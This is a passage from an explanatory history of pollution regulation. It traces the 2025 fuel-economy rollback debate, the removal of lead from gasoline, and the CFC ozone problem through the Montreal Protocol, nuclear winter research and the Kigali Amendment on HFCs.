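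The argument is now mainly about new car sales rather than lighter cars. The department attributes the lives saved to people replacing old cars with new ones that have better safety equipment. If fuel-saving technology makes new cars more expensive, some people keep driving a car without automatic braking. NHTSA's 2025 proposal adds that weaker standards would reduce the need to make vehicles lighter, and that people would drive less and have fewer crashes because driving would cost more per mile.

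The evidence on weight is weak. None of NHTSA's estimates of how weight affects deaths is statistically significant at the usual 95% level, though several are at 85%. The agency also accepts that making the heaviest vehicles lighter generally makes people outside them safer.

The effect of prices is plausible but small for any one buyer. The administration expects savings of $1,300 per vehicle, which is 2.6% of a $50,000 price. NHTSA assumed in its proposal that a 5% change in price changes sales by 2%, so sales would rise by about 1%. The increase should be smaller than that, because the agency assumes that buyers also consider the first three years of fuel costs, which would go up.

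The proposal also repeats, in more formal language, Iacocca's argument that manufacturers have limited capital and that a mileage standard should not make them divert it from safety to technology that customers reject. That would be crowding out within a company's budget. But the rule does not require companies to put the money they save into safety.

Any count of lives should include people harmed by the additional pollution. Dan Becker of the Center for Biological Diversity told NPR that the rollback would cost consumers "at the pump and at the doctor's office." NHTSA's analysis for the proposal valued each crash death at $14.1 million and changes in greenhouse gas emissions at zero, so it could hardly favor stricter standards on climate grounds.

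The older standards may also have had little effect by then, because Congress had eliminated the fines for missing them in July 2025. If carmakers had already stopped adding expensive technology to comply, weaker standards will not lower prices much or save many lives. Law360's *NHTSA Fuel Economy Regs Overhaul Crushes EV Ambitions* reports that environmental groups are preparing to challenge the new rule in court, even though it also carries no penalties.

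## From 1970: how smog control took lead out of gasoline

The smog limits that American carmakers fought in the 1970s also took most of the lead out of gasoline. Doctors had warned in the 1920s that lead from exhaust would slowly poison the public, but the federal government did nothing to limit it for almost fifty years. The federal rule that then required gas stations to sell unleaded fuel was meant to protect a pollution-control device.

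### The refinery deaths and the 1925 conference

Tetraethyl lead stops engine knock, in which fuel burns too early and wastes power. In the 1920s, a penny's worth could treat a gallon of gasoline. General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey sold it through a joint company called Ethyl. In the last week of October 1924, five workers died after making the additive at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey. Rosner and Markowitz report in *A 'Gift of God'?* that another 35 of the 49 workers had tremors, hallucinations or other signs of severe poisoning. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded gasoline.

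The companies blamed the workers for carelessness. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors engineer who had discovered what the additive could do and later developed CFCs, washed his hands in it in front of reporters. He said he could safely do so every day, although he had taken a long vacation in Florida the year before to recover from lead poisoning.

The deaths at first drew attention to the larger risk by making people ask whether exhaust was dangerous too. But they also led investigators to look for obvious illness in adults who worked with lead. General Motors was already paying for a study by the federal Bureau of Mines, under a contract that let Ethyl approve the results before publication. The day after the last victim died, the bureau announced that lead was unlikely to build up dangerously in the streets. According to *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005), critics such as Alice Hamilton, a Harvard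 physician and authority on industrial lead poisoning, objected that the bureau had kept its test animals in well-ventilated cages where lead dust could not collect.

The Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service, held a conference in Washington on May 20, 1925. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly every car would use leaded gasoline before the public noticed. Hamilton thought a factory might control its own hazards, but asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?" Henderson wanted companies to prove the additive harmless before selling it, but most of the health officials present were unwilling to ban it without proof of harm.

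The organizers dropped a planned discussion of substitutes. Company officials told the conference that no substitutes existed, although Kovarik found that General Motors researchers had studied several, including ethyl alcohol. Even modest doubts about lead would have been a good reason to choose a substitute if people had known that one would work.

Ethyl suspended sales, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee of university scientists. They studied 252 people, mostly drivers and garage workers in two Ohio cities, some of whom had used leaded gasoline for two years. After seven months they reported "no good grounds" for a ban. Their study could detect rapid poisoning, but not harm that took decades, and it included no children. The committee warned that longer use might cause chronic disease and urged Congress to pay for more research, but that never happened.

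### Robert Kehoe's threshold

Ethyl paid for the research instead. Robert Kehoe, the company's medical director and a professor at the University of Cincinnati, directed it. He argued that people absorb lead naturally, that the body can cope with it, that it does no harm below a threshold, and that the public was far below that threshold. He put the threshold for adults at 80 micrograms (millionths of a gram) per deciliter (tenth of a liter) of blood, above which doctors could see symptoms.

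This view left little reason to study ordinary people. Kehoe thought lead in the body was natural because everyone had it, but it might have come from industry. A threshold based on visible symptoms also excluded any effect too small for a doctor to notice in one patient, such as the loss of a few IQ points.

Hardly anyone outside the industry tested these ideas for forty years, partly for lack of money and equipment. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* notes that few laboratories could measure small amounts of lead until the late 1960s.

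Nobody checked the estimates of exposure either. One member of the 1925 committee relied on an Ethyl test in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine, and calculated that traffic would add about 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic meter of air. In 1961 the Public Health Service found 1.4 to 25 micrograms per cubic meter in three cities. Traffic had grown enormously by then, but independent researchers could have discovered the problem much earlier with funding.

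### Clair Patterson finds lead everywhere

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), began studying lead contamination while trying to date the Earth. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so the proportions of different lead isotopes (atoms of the same element with different weights) in a meteorite show how long ago the solar system formed. In the 1950s Patterson used this method to calculate that the Earth is about 4.55 billion years old. But lead from the air, his clothes and his hair kept getting into the samples, so he had to invent much stricter ways of keeping a laboratory clean. He concluded that earlier researchers had mistaken contamination for the natural level of lead.

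Isotopes also helped show where the lead came from. Patterson and his colleagues found the same mixture of isotopes in Los Angeles air, San Diego gasoline and snow high on Mount Lassen in northern California. Lead that had settled on the nearby ocean floor in prehistoric times had a different mixture.

Caltech's *Lead*, a summary of Patterson's argument from October 1965, gives these estimates of how much lead a person's body absorbed each day:

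| Source | Natural conditions (micrograms) | City dweller in 1965 (micrograms) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| Air | 0.004 | 10 |
| Total | About 1 | 31 |

A city dweller therefore absorbed about 30 times the natural amount, and smoking a pack and a half of cigarettes a day added 10 micrograms. People took in far more lead from food and drink than from the air, as Kehoe had emphasized, but most of the lead in food passes through the body. By Patterson's figures, people in cities absorbed half as much lead from the air as from food. Some of the lead in food came from exhaust that had settled on crops, and Patterson used fallout research on strontium-90 to estimate how much stayed on the plants.

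Patterson estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. Their blood contained 0.25 parts per million on average, and recognized poisoning began at 0.5 to 0.8. The average American seemed to have a margin of safety when compared with a poisoned worker, but Patterson used people before industry as his baseline and saw "severe chronic lead insult."

His argument had two weak points. He had inferred the natural level of lead from the chemistry of similar metals because he could not yet measure it, and an unnaturally high level, though worrying, did not prove that anyone was ill. Polar ice and deep-sea sediments later confirmed the contamination, but evidence of illness had to come from medical research.

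Kehoe reviewed Patterson's 1965 paper, called him "woefully ignorant," and recommended that the journal publish it so that other scientists could demolish it. Patterson lost his research funding. Members of Caltech's board of visitors who worked for the oil industry also pressed his dean to dismiss him, according to Kovarik, though he kept his job.

The dispute made Patterson's work less useful even to people who believed him. Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson, who drafted the first federal health limits on lead in gasoline for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), recall in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009) that the agency thought Patterson was probably right but did not base its case on his work. His findings did not show how much harm a given amount of lead in gasoline would do, and the agency feared that a successful court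 challenge to them might bring down the whole rule.

### Catalytic converters need unleaded fuel

Carmakers planned to use catalytic converters to meet the emission limits in the Clean Air Act of 1970. In a converter, exhaust flows over a thin layer of metals such as platinum, which help turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Lead from gasoline deactivates the metals, so a car with a converter pollutes more and more if it runs on leaded fuel.

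In January 1973 EPA required most large gas stations to sell at least one unleaded grade by July 1974. Unleaded gasoline could contain no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon, compared with up to 4 grams in leaded gasoline. Oil companies sued, but a federal appeals court upheld nearly all of the rule in *Amoco Oil Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Wright, 1974). The court observed that refining gasoline without lead was neither difficult nor very expensive. The companies' main problem was cleaning old lead out of their pipes and tanks.

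The converter also made General Motors a powerful ally of lead's opponents. The company had helped introduce leaded gasoline, but it had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and in 1973 its president expected most of its 1975 cars to have converters. It now needed gas stations to sell unleaded gasoline, a more direct reason to want the fuel than concern for children's health had ever given a large industry.

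But cars already on the road had no converters and could burn leaded gasoline until their owners scrapped them. Some owners of new cars also used leaded fuel to save a few cents, which ruined their converters and made both smog and lead pollution worse. In *Getting the Lead Out*, Nader complained that federal energy officials had let stations charge more for unleaded gasoline.

### Gasoline or paint?

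EPA was writing a separate rule to protect health, which would reduce the total lead in gasoline by 60 to 65%. Many public health experts opposed it. Lead paint caused the worst poisoning in children, and Bridbord and Hanson recall considerable concern that work on gasoline would take attention and money away from paint. The concern may have been entirely sincere, but the gasoline industry used it to seek support from scientists who studied paint, which helped turn the federal health department against the rule.

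Little evidence suggests that the fear came true. In 1976, when the gasoline limits were just taking effect, a federal court remarked that there was still no concentrated national effort to remove old paint, so the neglect predated the limits. In 1978 the government banned lead in new house paint.

The gasoline limits also helped researchers study lead from every source. In the early 1970s virtually all American children had more than 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, so researchers had almost no one with low exposure to compare them with. Once levels fell, scientists could detect harm from much smaller amounts, and health officials lowered their level of concern from 40 micrograms to 10. The lower level also applied to children who had swallowed lead paint. None of this evidence suggests that cities would have removed old paint faster if gasoline had never become an issue, though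 they might have.

Opponents of the health rule also argued that it was unnecessary, because cars with converters would gradually replace the rest. The remedy for smog could thus have given people false reassurance about lead. Bridbord and Hanson wanted a separate rule partly because it would work faster, and partly as insurance in case carmakers invented an engine that met the smog limits on leaded fuel.

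### The court decides what counts as danger

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, won a court order that forced EPA to reach a decision, and EPA issued the health rule in late 1973. EPA (1973) estimated that the rule would cost less than a tenth of a cent per gallon. Ethyl and other companies sued, and a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit blocked the rule. The full court reversed the panel by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

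The Clean Air Act allowed EPA to restrict fuel additives that "will endanger" public health. The companies said this required proof of actual harm. The court's majority disagreed, reasoning that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it, and held that EPA could act on a significant risk before anyone could prove an injury. The ruling was less precautionary than the approach Henderson had asked for in 1925, because EPA still had to show that the risk was significant.

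The companies also wanted EPA to judge lead from gasoline separately from lead in food and paint. To use invented figures, suppose each of these three sources adds 15 micrograms of lead per deciliter of a child's blood, and harm begins at 40. The total of 45 is harmful, but regulators who had to judge each source separately could never act, because none reaches 40 alone. Removing any one source would lower the total to a safe 30. The court allowed EPA to consider the total and to start with gasoline, which accounted for about 90% of the lead in the air and was the easiest source to control.

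### Blood lead falls

The strongest evidence that small amounts of lead harm children came after this decision. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and his colleagues published a study of more than 2,000 schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. Like the St. Louis researchers who studied fallout, they collected baby teeth. They compared 58 children whose teeth had high levels of lead with 100 whose teeth had low levels. None had obvious lead poisoning, but the children with more lead scored about four points lower on an IQ test, and teachers rated children with more lead as more distractible. Lead is more common in poor neighborhoods, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between families, and critics disputed how well they had done it. Later studies supported the finding.

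In a national health survey, average blood lead fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per deciliter, closely following the decline in refiners' use of lead in gasoline. If exhaust had been as unimportant as the industry claimed, blood lead should hardly have changed. Exposure from paint and food was falling too, but Bridbord and Hanson note that studies on six continents have found the same close relationship with gasoline.

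The Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits in the early 1980s, but EPA instead cut the lead allowed in leaded gasoline by about 90%, to 0.1 grams per gallon, starting in January 1986. In a 1985 cost-benefit analysis led by the economist Joel Schwartz, EPA estimated that the cut would cost about $600 million in the first year and bring benefits worth roughly three times that, even without counting the uncertain effects on adults' blood pressure. Those effects might be large, since Type Investigations (2000) reports that a 1985 EPA study attributed as many as 5,000 deaths a year to heart disease caused by lead. The cut also meant fewer ruined converters, a benefit included in the main analysis, so a measure taken for health now helped to reduce smog as well.

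A 1990 law required refiners to remove the last lead from American gasoline for road vehicles by 1996, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline*. By 1999–2002, the share of young American children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood was 98% lower than in the late 1970s.

Other countries were slower. EPA's *Working Catalysts Required on Imported Cars* (1975) says that only the United States, Canada and Mexico then sold unleaded gasoline, and *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* dates the worldwide peak in lead poisoning to the 1970s and 1980s. In July 2021, Algeria became the last country to end sales of leaded gasoline for road vehicles, though small propeller planes still use leaded fuel.

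Smog control removed lead from gasoline partly by luck, because lead happens to ruin catalytic converters. If carmakers had found a device that tolerated lead, they could have reduced smog and left lead in gasoline. Countries that did not yet require converters had to act on lead for its own sake, and many waited decades.

The campaign against smog created the agency and the law that regulators in the United States used against lead. Attention to smog did not cause the long delay before that, since officials had left research on lead to the industry long before smog became a public issue in the 1940s. But children had been breathing lead for decades by the time concern about a second problem led to its regulation.

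### What replaced lead

Refiners still had to prevent knock, and one way was to add more aromatics, a group of chemicals that includes benzene, which causes cancer. EPA expected aromatics' share of gasoline to rise from 22% to 29%. The Clean Air Act required the agency to find that emissions from a likely substitute would be less dangerous than those from lead. EPA concluded that they would be, because cars and refineries produced only about 2% of all aromatic emissions and exhaust limits would reduce those too.

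*The Low-Sulfur Unleaded Gasoline Problem* (1975) discusses reports that converters could turn sulfur in gasoline into a harmful acid mist. Refiners estimated that removing most of the sulfur would cost $3.7 billion.

The worst trouble came from methyl tertiary-butyl ether (MTBE), another additive that prevents knock. It dissolves easily in water and breaks down slowly, so when an underground gasoline tank leaks, MTBE travels farther than the rest of the fuel. It also causes cancer in rats and mice, though there were no studies of its effects on people. Santa Monica, California, found it in drinking water in 1995 and eventually closed wells that had supplied more than half of its water.

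McGarity (2004), in *MTBE*, concludes that removing lead had not backfired, even though MTBE contaminated wells. Refiners would probably not have used MTBE if EPA had left lead alone, but by the time he wrote, less than 5% of MTBE was used to prevent knock. Most went into the cleaner-burning gasoline that Congress had required in 1990 for the most polluted cities. McGarity adds that without the limits on lead, hundreds of thousands of city children would have suffered mental impairment. That harm would have been far greater than the cost of contaminated wells.

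EPA did not consider groundwater when it approved MTBE in 1979. The law required it to consider only whether the additive would damage converters or increase exhaust emissions, and MTBE passed. According to McGarity, the agency could not have known about the danger to groundwater then, because manufacturers had produced so little information about the chemical. Oil companies knew far more than EPA did about how badly underground tanks were leaking. Lead had to be removed from gasoline to protect converters, and the same concern allowed in a chemical that polluted drinking water. McGarity thinks the fairest comparison is with a country that had removed lead, tested MTBE properly and repaired its tanks.

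## From 1974: CFCs, the ozone layer, nuclear winter and climate

Refrigerator makers adopted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to make kitchens safer. Among the common refrigerants of the 1920s, ammonia, methyl chloride and sulfur dioxide were toxic and corrosive, and butane burned easily, according to Chemistry World's *Which chemist's work has touched the most lives?* CFCs removed both dangers. They also damaged the ozone layer, but nobody suspected this for more than forty years.

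### A gas that was safe to breathe

General Motors, which owned the refrigerator company Frigidaire, gave the problem of finding a new refrigerant gas to Thomas Midgley, who had already introduced lead into gasoline. Charles Kettering, General Motors' research director, says in his radio talk *Twice in a Lifetime* that the gas had to be non-flammable, non-toxic, non-irritating and inexpensive.

Midgley started from the periodic table in the fall of 1928, according to the magazine Invention & Technology. Among the elements found in known refrigerants, compounds became less flammable from left to right across the table and less toxic from bottom to top. Both trends pointed to fluorine. This was surprising because many fluorine compounds are poisonous, but the bond between carbon and fluorine seemed unusually stable. According to an EBSCO reference article on the invention, a wrong boiling point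 in a handbook first led Midgley's colleagues to consider fluorine compounds.

The team soon made dichlorodifluoromethane, now called CFC-12 and first sold as Freon. In 1930 Midgley inhaled the gas in front of the American Chemical Society and blew out a candle with it to show that it was not toxic or flammable.

All of Kettering's safety requirements concerned people near the refrigerator. The gas met them because it hardly reacted with anything, and for the same reason it lasted for decades after it leaked out. In 1930 no instrument could have detected the small amounts in the open air, so it is hard to blame Midgley for missing the danger, though one can blame him in the case of lead.

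### Where the ozone warning came from

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 30 miles up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and damage crops.

People first worried about losing the ozone layer because of airplanes. In 1970 the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen showed that nitrogen oxides could destroy ozone. Congress was then deciding whether to keep paying for a supersonic airliner that would release these gases in the stratosphere. In March 1971 the physicist James McDonald told a House subcommittee that a fleet of these planes could cause thousands of additional skin cancers a year. Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, calculated that 500 of them might cut the ozone layer in half. Congress canceled the project that month, mostly because of its cost and noise,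 but the government then paid hundreds of scientists to study the stratosphere for several years. Most later estimates of the damage were much lower than Johnston's, but by 1974 a group of researchers could quickly check a new claim about ozone.

The measurements of CFCs came from James Lovelock, an English scientist who in 1957 had invented a detector extremely sensitive to compounds containing chlorine. Chemists used it to find traces of pesticides such as DDT in food and wildlife. In 1971 Lovelock took one of the detectors aboard the research ship *Shackleton* and found a CFC in the air over the North and South Atlantic. He wrote in 1973 that the gas posed "no conceivable hazard."

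Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about these results at an Atomic Energy Commission conference in 1972. He had trained under Willard Libby, the inventor of carbon dating, who later championed the commission's secret collection of human bone for fallout research. Rowland specialized in "hot atoms," atoms that nuclear reactions eject so fast that they break chemical bonds in whatever they hit. According to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Prof. Dr. F. Sherwood Rowland*, the commission supported this work for many years.

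In 1973 Rowland asked the commission for permission to study what happened to CFCs in the atmosphere. Rowland (1995) recalled in a Nobel lecture that the commission agreed, provided he took the money from his existing work on radioactivity. The ozone warning therefore began with a small diversion of funds from one subject to another. Radiochemistry seems to have lost nothing by it, and Rowland probably couldn't have started so quickly without the commission's money.

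### How CFCs destroy ozone

Mario Molina joined Rowland's group as a postdoctoral researcher and took up the question. They looked for anything in the lower atmosphere that would remove CFCs, and found nothing. The gases do not dissolve in rain, and sunlight near the ground does not break them down. Over several years, air currents mix them upward into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to split off a chlorine atom:

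CCl₂F₂ + ultraviolet light → CClF₂ + Cl

The free chlorine atom (Cl) then takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

The chlorine monoxide soon meets one of the single oxygen atoms (O) that sunlight produces at that height, and gives up its own:

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again and can react with another ozone molecule. One atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it forms a more stable compound, such as hydrogen chloride, and eventually returns to the ground in rain. Rowland (1987) called this a "long chain reaction," and it explains why such a scarce gas could affect the ozone layer.

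Molina and Rowland published their theory in *Nature* in June 1974. They estimated that CFCs would remain in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years, which meant that a modest cut in production would not stop the damage from growing. Suppose, with invented figures, that the atmosphere contains 4,000 units of a CFC, sunlight destroys 1% of it a year, and people release another 400 units a year. The total grows by 360 units in the first year. If people halve their releases, it still grows by 160. It falls only if releases drop below 40 units, a cut of more than 90%.

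### The spray-can ban

Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use in the early 1970s. They were an easy target because they were common household products, manufacturers could replace the propellant cheaply, and few people thought deodorant was worth a risk of skin cancer. Sales fell from 1975, before any national rule existed. In 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs as propellants in nearly all sprays, and Canada, Norway and Sweden adopted similar bans. CFCs remained in use in refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam, and as industrial solvents.

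The main manufacturers published their combined production of the two most common types, CFC-11 and CFC-12. Their figures leave out the Soviet Union and China.

| Year | CFC-11 and CFC-12 produced (metric tons) | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | About 810,000 | Molina and Rowland publish |
| 1978 | About 680,000 | American ban on most CFC sprays |
| 1982 | About 600,000 | Recession |
| 1985 | About 700,000 | Discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole |
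| 1987 | About 810,000 | Montreal Protocol |

Production kept falling for several years after the ban and did not fully recover until 1987, although popular accounts often say it recovered quickly. Even in 1982, when production was lowest, companies made far more of the two gases than the atmosphere could remove. They made about 6 million tons between the ban and the treaty, and roughly two-thirds of the CFC-12 released in those years is still in the air. Electronics companies were also buying more and more of another type, CFC-113, to clean circuit boards.

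By most accounts, press and public interest in ozone dropped soon after the ban. In 1980 EPA proposed a limit on all CFC production, but companies that used the gases organized against it, and the Reagan administration shelved it. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, stopped most of its research on substitutes around the same time. Anne Gorsuch, who ran EPA from 1981 to 1983, later wrote about the ozone scare as old news.

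This looks like false reassurance, but scientists may also have become less worried. National Research Council committees lowered their estimate of how much ozone would eventually disappear if production continued, from about 16% in 1979 to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. The timing suggests that both explanations are partly right. Interest was already falling in 1979, when the official estimate was highest, so lower estimates cannot have started the decline, but they probably helped prolong it.

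Governments that had banned CFC sprays do not seem to have become complacent about ozone. By the mid-1980s the United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden were among the countries pressing for international limits, while the European Community, which had only reduced its use of CFCs in sprays, resisted. The countries with bans may already have been more worried. They also had a selfish reason to propose a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, since they had already paid for their own. Even so, their spray bans made it easier for them to ask for more, and if the bans reassured anyone, it was probably the public.

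Rowland continued to argue for wider controls through these years. According to a memoir published by the National Academy of Sciences (2024), much of the chemistry community was skeptical of his willingness to speak out about what research implied for policy.

### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. The usual October reading had been around 300 Dobson units, enough ozone to form a layer three millimeters thick at ground level. It had dropped to about 200, enough for a layer of two millimeters.

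No one had predicted this. Scientists had expected, based on the theory, a loss of a few percent spread over the globe and many decades. Susan Solomon and others soon worked out the cause. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air in the stratosphere, which becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form. Chemical reactions on the cloud particles convert chlorine from stable compounds into forms that sunlight breaks apart, and when the sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys ozone quickly. The official estimates of 1984 had been reassuringly low partly because the models left out the most important reactions over Antarctica.

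The Natural Resources Defense Council, which had forced EPA to decide on leaded gasoline, had already sued the agency in 1984 to make it act on CFCs. A 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act required EPA to regulate anything that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and endanger public health, and the agency had in effect said in 1980 that CFCs met this test. The settlement gave EPA a 1987 deadline to propose a rule or explain why none was needed. American companies now faced possible limits at home that their foreign competitors would escape, which made a treaty more attractive to them. In 1986 DuPont and an alliance of CFC users announced that they would accept international limits.

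The wording of the 1977 Clean Air Act amendment came out of the campaign against lead. Congress endorsed the court decision that had let EPA restrict leaded gasoline before anyone could prove an injury, and wrote the same approach into several parts of the law, including the part on ozone. Without that wording, EPA could have waited for evidence of skin cancers, which take decades to develop.

Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Negotiators had agreed to leave the ozone hole out of their formal arguments because its cause was still uncertain, but every delegate knew about the hole, and it very likely influenced them. Aircraft flying out of Chile were collecting the decisive evidence of its cause that same month. Once the cause was clear, governments strengthened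 the treaty repeatedly, and industrial countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996.

The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers the treaty, reports that countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Recovery is slow because the gases last so long. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that the amount of these gases in the Antarctic stratosphere has declined by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. The last complete assessment by the organization and the UN Environment Programme, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica.

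Single years are weak evidence about this trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, attributes the size of the 2026 hole to an unusually strong polar vortex and says recovery is still on track. It estimates that the same weather would have produced a hole 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the atmosphere still held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

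A newer concern is that the treaty does not limit CFCs and similar gases that factories use as raw material for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that the negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of this material would escape and that production would decline, but neither assumption has held. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these leaks, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) describes the decline of the network of stations that would detect such a delay. At their meeting in November 2026, the treaty's members could not agree on how to fill the gaps in the network.

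### Ozone research leads to nuclear winter

Research on ozone also revealed what may be the worst consequence of a nuclear war. A nuclear fireball makes nitrogen oxides, the gases that had caused concern about supersonic planes. In the early 1970s Harold Johnston's group, which included a student named John Birks, checked the predictions about aircraft by examining whether past bomb tests had damaged the ozone layer. In 1975 a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that a large nuclear war could destroy a third or more of the ozone over the Northern Hemisphere.

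A few years later *Ambio*, a Swedish environmental journal, asked Crutzen to write about the atmosphere after a nuclear war. Crutzen and Birks at first expected the article to be mainly about ozone, but then they began to estimate how much would burn. In *The Atmosphere After a Nuclear War* (1982), they assumed fires across about 400,000 square miles of forest and calculated that the smoke could reduce noon sunlight in summer by a factor of 2 to 150. They warned that farming in the Northern Hemisphere might become almost impossible.

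The range is so wide because of how smoke blocks light. Each additional layer stops roughly the same fraction of whatever light is left:

fraction of sunlight reaching the ground ≈ e^(−k × amount of smoke)

Here k depends on the size and color of the particles. If a certain amount of smoke lets through one-tenth of the light, twice as much smoke lets through one-hundredth. A small disagreement about how much burns can therefore lead to a large one about how dark it gets.

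Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues added smoke from burning cities and calculated how far temperatures would fall. Their results, published in December 1983, showed that land far from the coasts could stay below freezing for months, even in summer. Turco named the effect "nuclear winter." In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a model that included the warming influence of the oceans and got a milder result, which some people called "nuclear autumn." More recent models suggest that the cooling would last for years. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. Critics mainly dispute how much of a modern city would burn and how much of the smoke would rise high enough to stay in the air.

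Nuclear winter gained wide publicity only in late 1983, after the Freeze campaign's largest rally, so it could not have started that movement. But it gave people everywhere a reason to fear a war between two distant countries, much as fallout had in the 1950s. Its discovery is also a direct example of concern about one risk leading to knowledge of a much larger one. Crutzen and Birks had the right training because governments had worried about airplanes' effect on ozone, and the two scientists found the danger from smoke while looking for something else.

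### The treaty's effect on climate

CFCs also trap heat. Veerabhadran Ramanathan, then at NASA, showed in 1975 that they were powerful greenhouse gases, so the measures that protected ozone also slowed global warming. Guus Velders and colleagues estimated by how much in *The Importance of the Montreal Protocol in Protecting Climate* (2007). They compared actual emissions with what they would have been if the use of CFCs had continued to grow, and converted the difference into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide:

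carbon dioxide equivalent = mass of gas released × its warming effect per kilogram relative to carbon dioxide

Velders and colleagues calculated that by 2010 the Montreal Protocol would prevent the equivalent of about 11 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. That was five or six times the reduction that governments had promised for 2008 to 2012 under the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set limits on greenhouse gases. The estimate depends on an assumption about how fast CFC use would have grown, and the net benefit is somewhat smaller because ozone also traps heat, so its destruction had a slight cooling effect. Even so, the Montreal Protocol did more for the climate in those years than Kyoto did, although it was adopted because of concerns about skin cancer and crops.

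It also created a new problem. Manufacturers first replaced many CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do almost none. Both trap heat. The approximate figures for common refrigerants show how the dangers changed:

| Refrigerant | Danger in the home | Damage to ozone, compared with CFC-11 | Warming per kilogram over 100 years, compared with carbon dioxide |
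|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfur dioxide | Poisonous | None | Close to none |
| CFC-12 | Low | About the same | 10,000 times |
| HCFC-22 | Low | One-twentieth | 1,800 times |
| HFC-134a | Low | Almost none | 1,400 times |
| Isobutane | Flammable | None | Less than 5 times |

Many new household refrigerators contain isobutane, a close relative of the butane that Midgley was trying to replace. Its main hazard is fire, but a modern refrigerator needs only a few ounces, in a sealed system.

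HFCs did less harm to the climate per kilogram than the CFCs they replaced, but their use grew quickly. By 2016, it was rising by 10% to 15% a year, because of the phase-out and because more people were buying air conditioners, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). HFC emissions reached the equivalent of 1.45 billion tons of carbon dioxide in 2020, enough to offset roughly an eighth of the climate benefit of 11 billion tons a year that Velders and colleagues estimated for 2010.

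Governments dealt with this by extending the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty. In October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, they agreed to reduce HFCs, the first chemicals in the treaty that do not themselves deplete ozone. Richer countries must cut production and consumption by 85% by 2036, and developing countries by 80% or 85% in the 2040s. The treaty suited the task because it limits what companies make and sell, which is easier to check than what leaks out of millions of machines. It also had a fund to help poorer countries and had regulated the same industry for decades.

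By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the Kigali Amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) reports that the 2022 assessment estimated the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. But scientists still measure far more HFC-23, one of the most powerful of these gases, than countries say they release.

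Future efforts to limit warming could harm the ozone layer. Some researchers propose cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. According to NOAA's summary of the 2022 assessment, this could deepen the Antarctic ozone hole and delay its recovery.

### Confusing the ozone hole with global warming

Many people came to believe, mistakenly, that the ozone hole causes global warming by letting in more sunlight. The hole does let in more ultraviolet light, but this has little to do with the warming, which happens mainly because carbon dioxide and other gases keep heat from escaping. The mistake is understandable, since CFCs contribute to both problems and the news often covered them together. In June 1986, Senator John Chafee also held hearings on ozone depletion and the greenhouse effect together.

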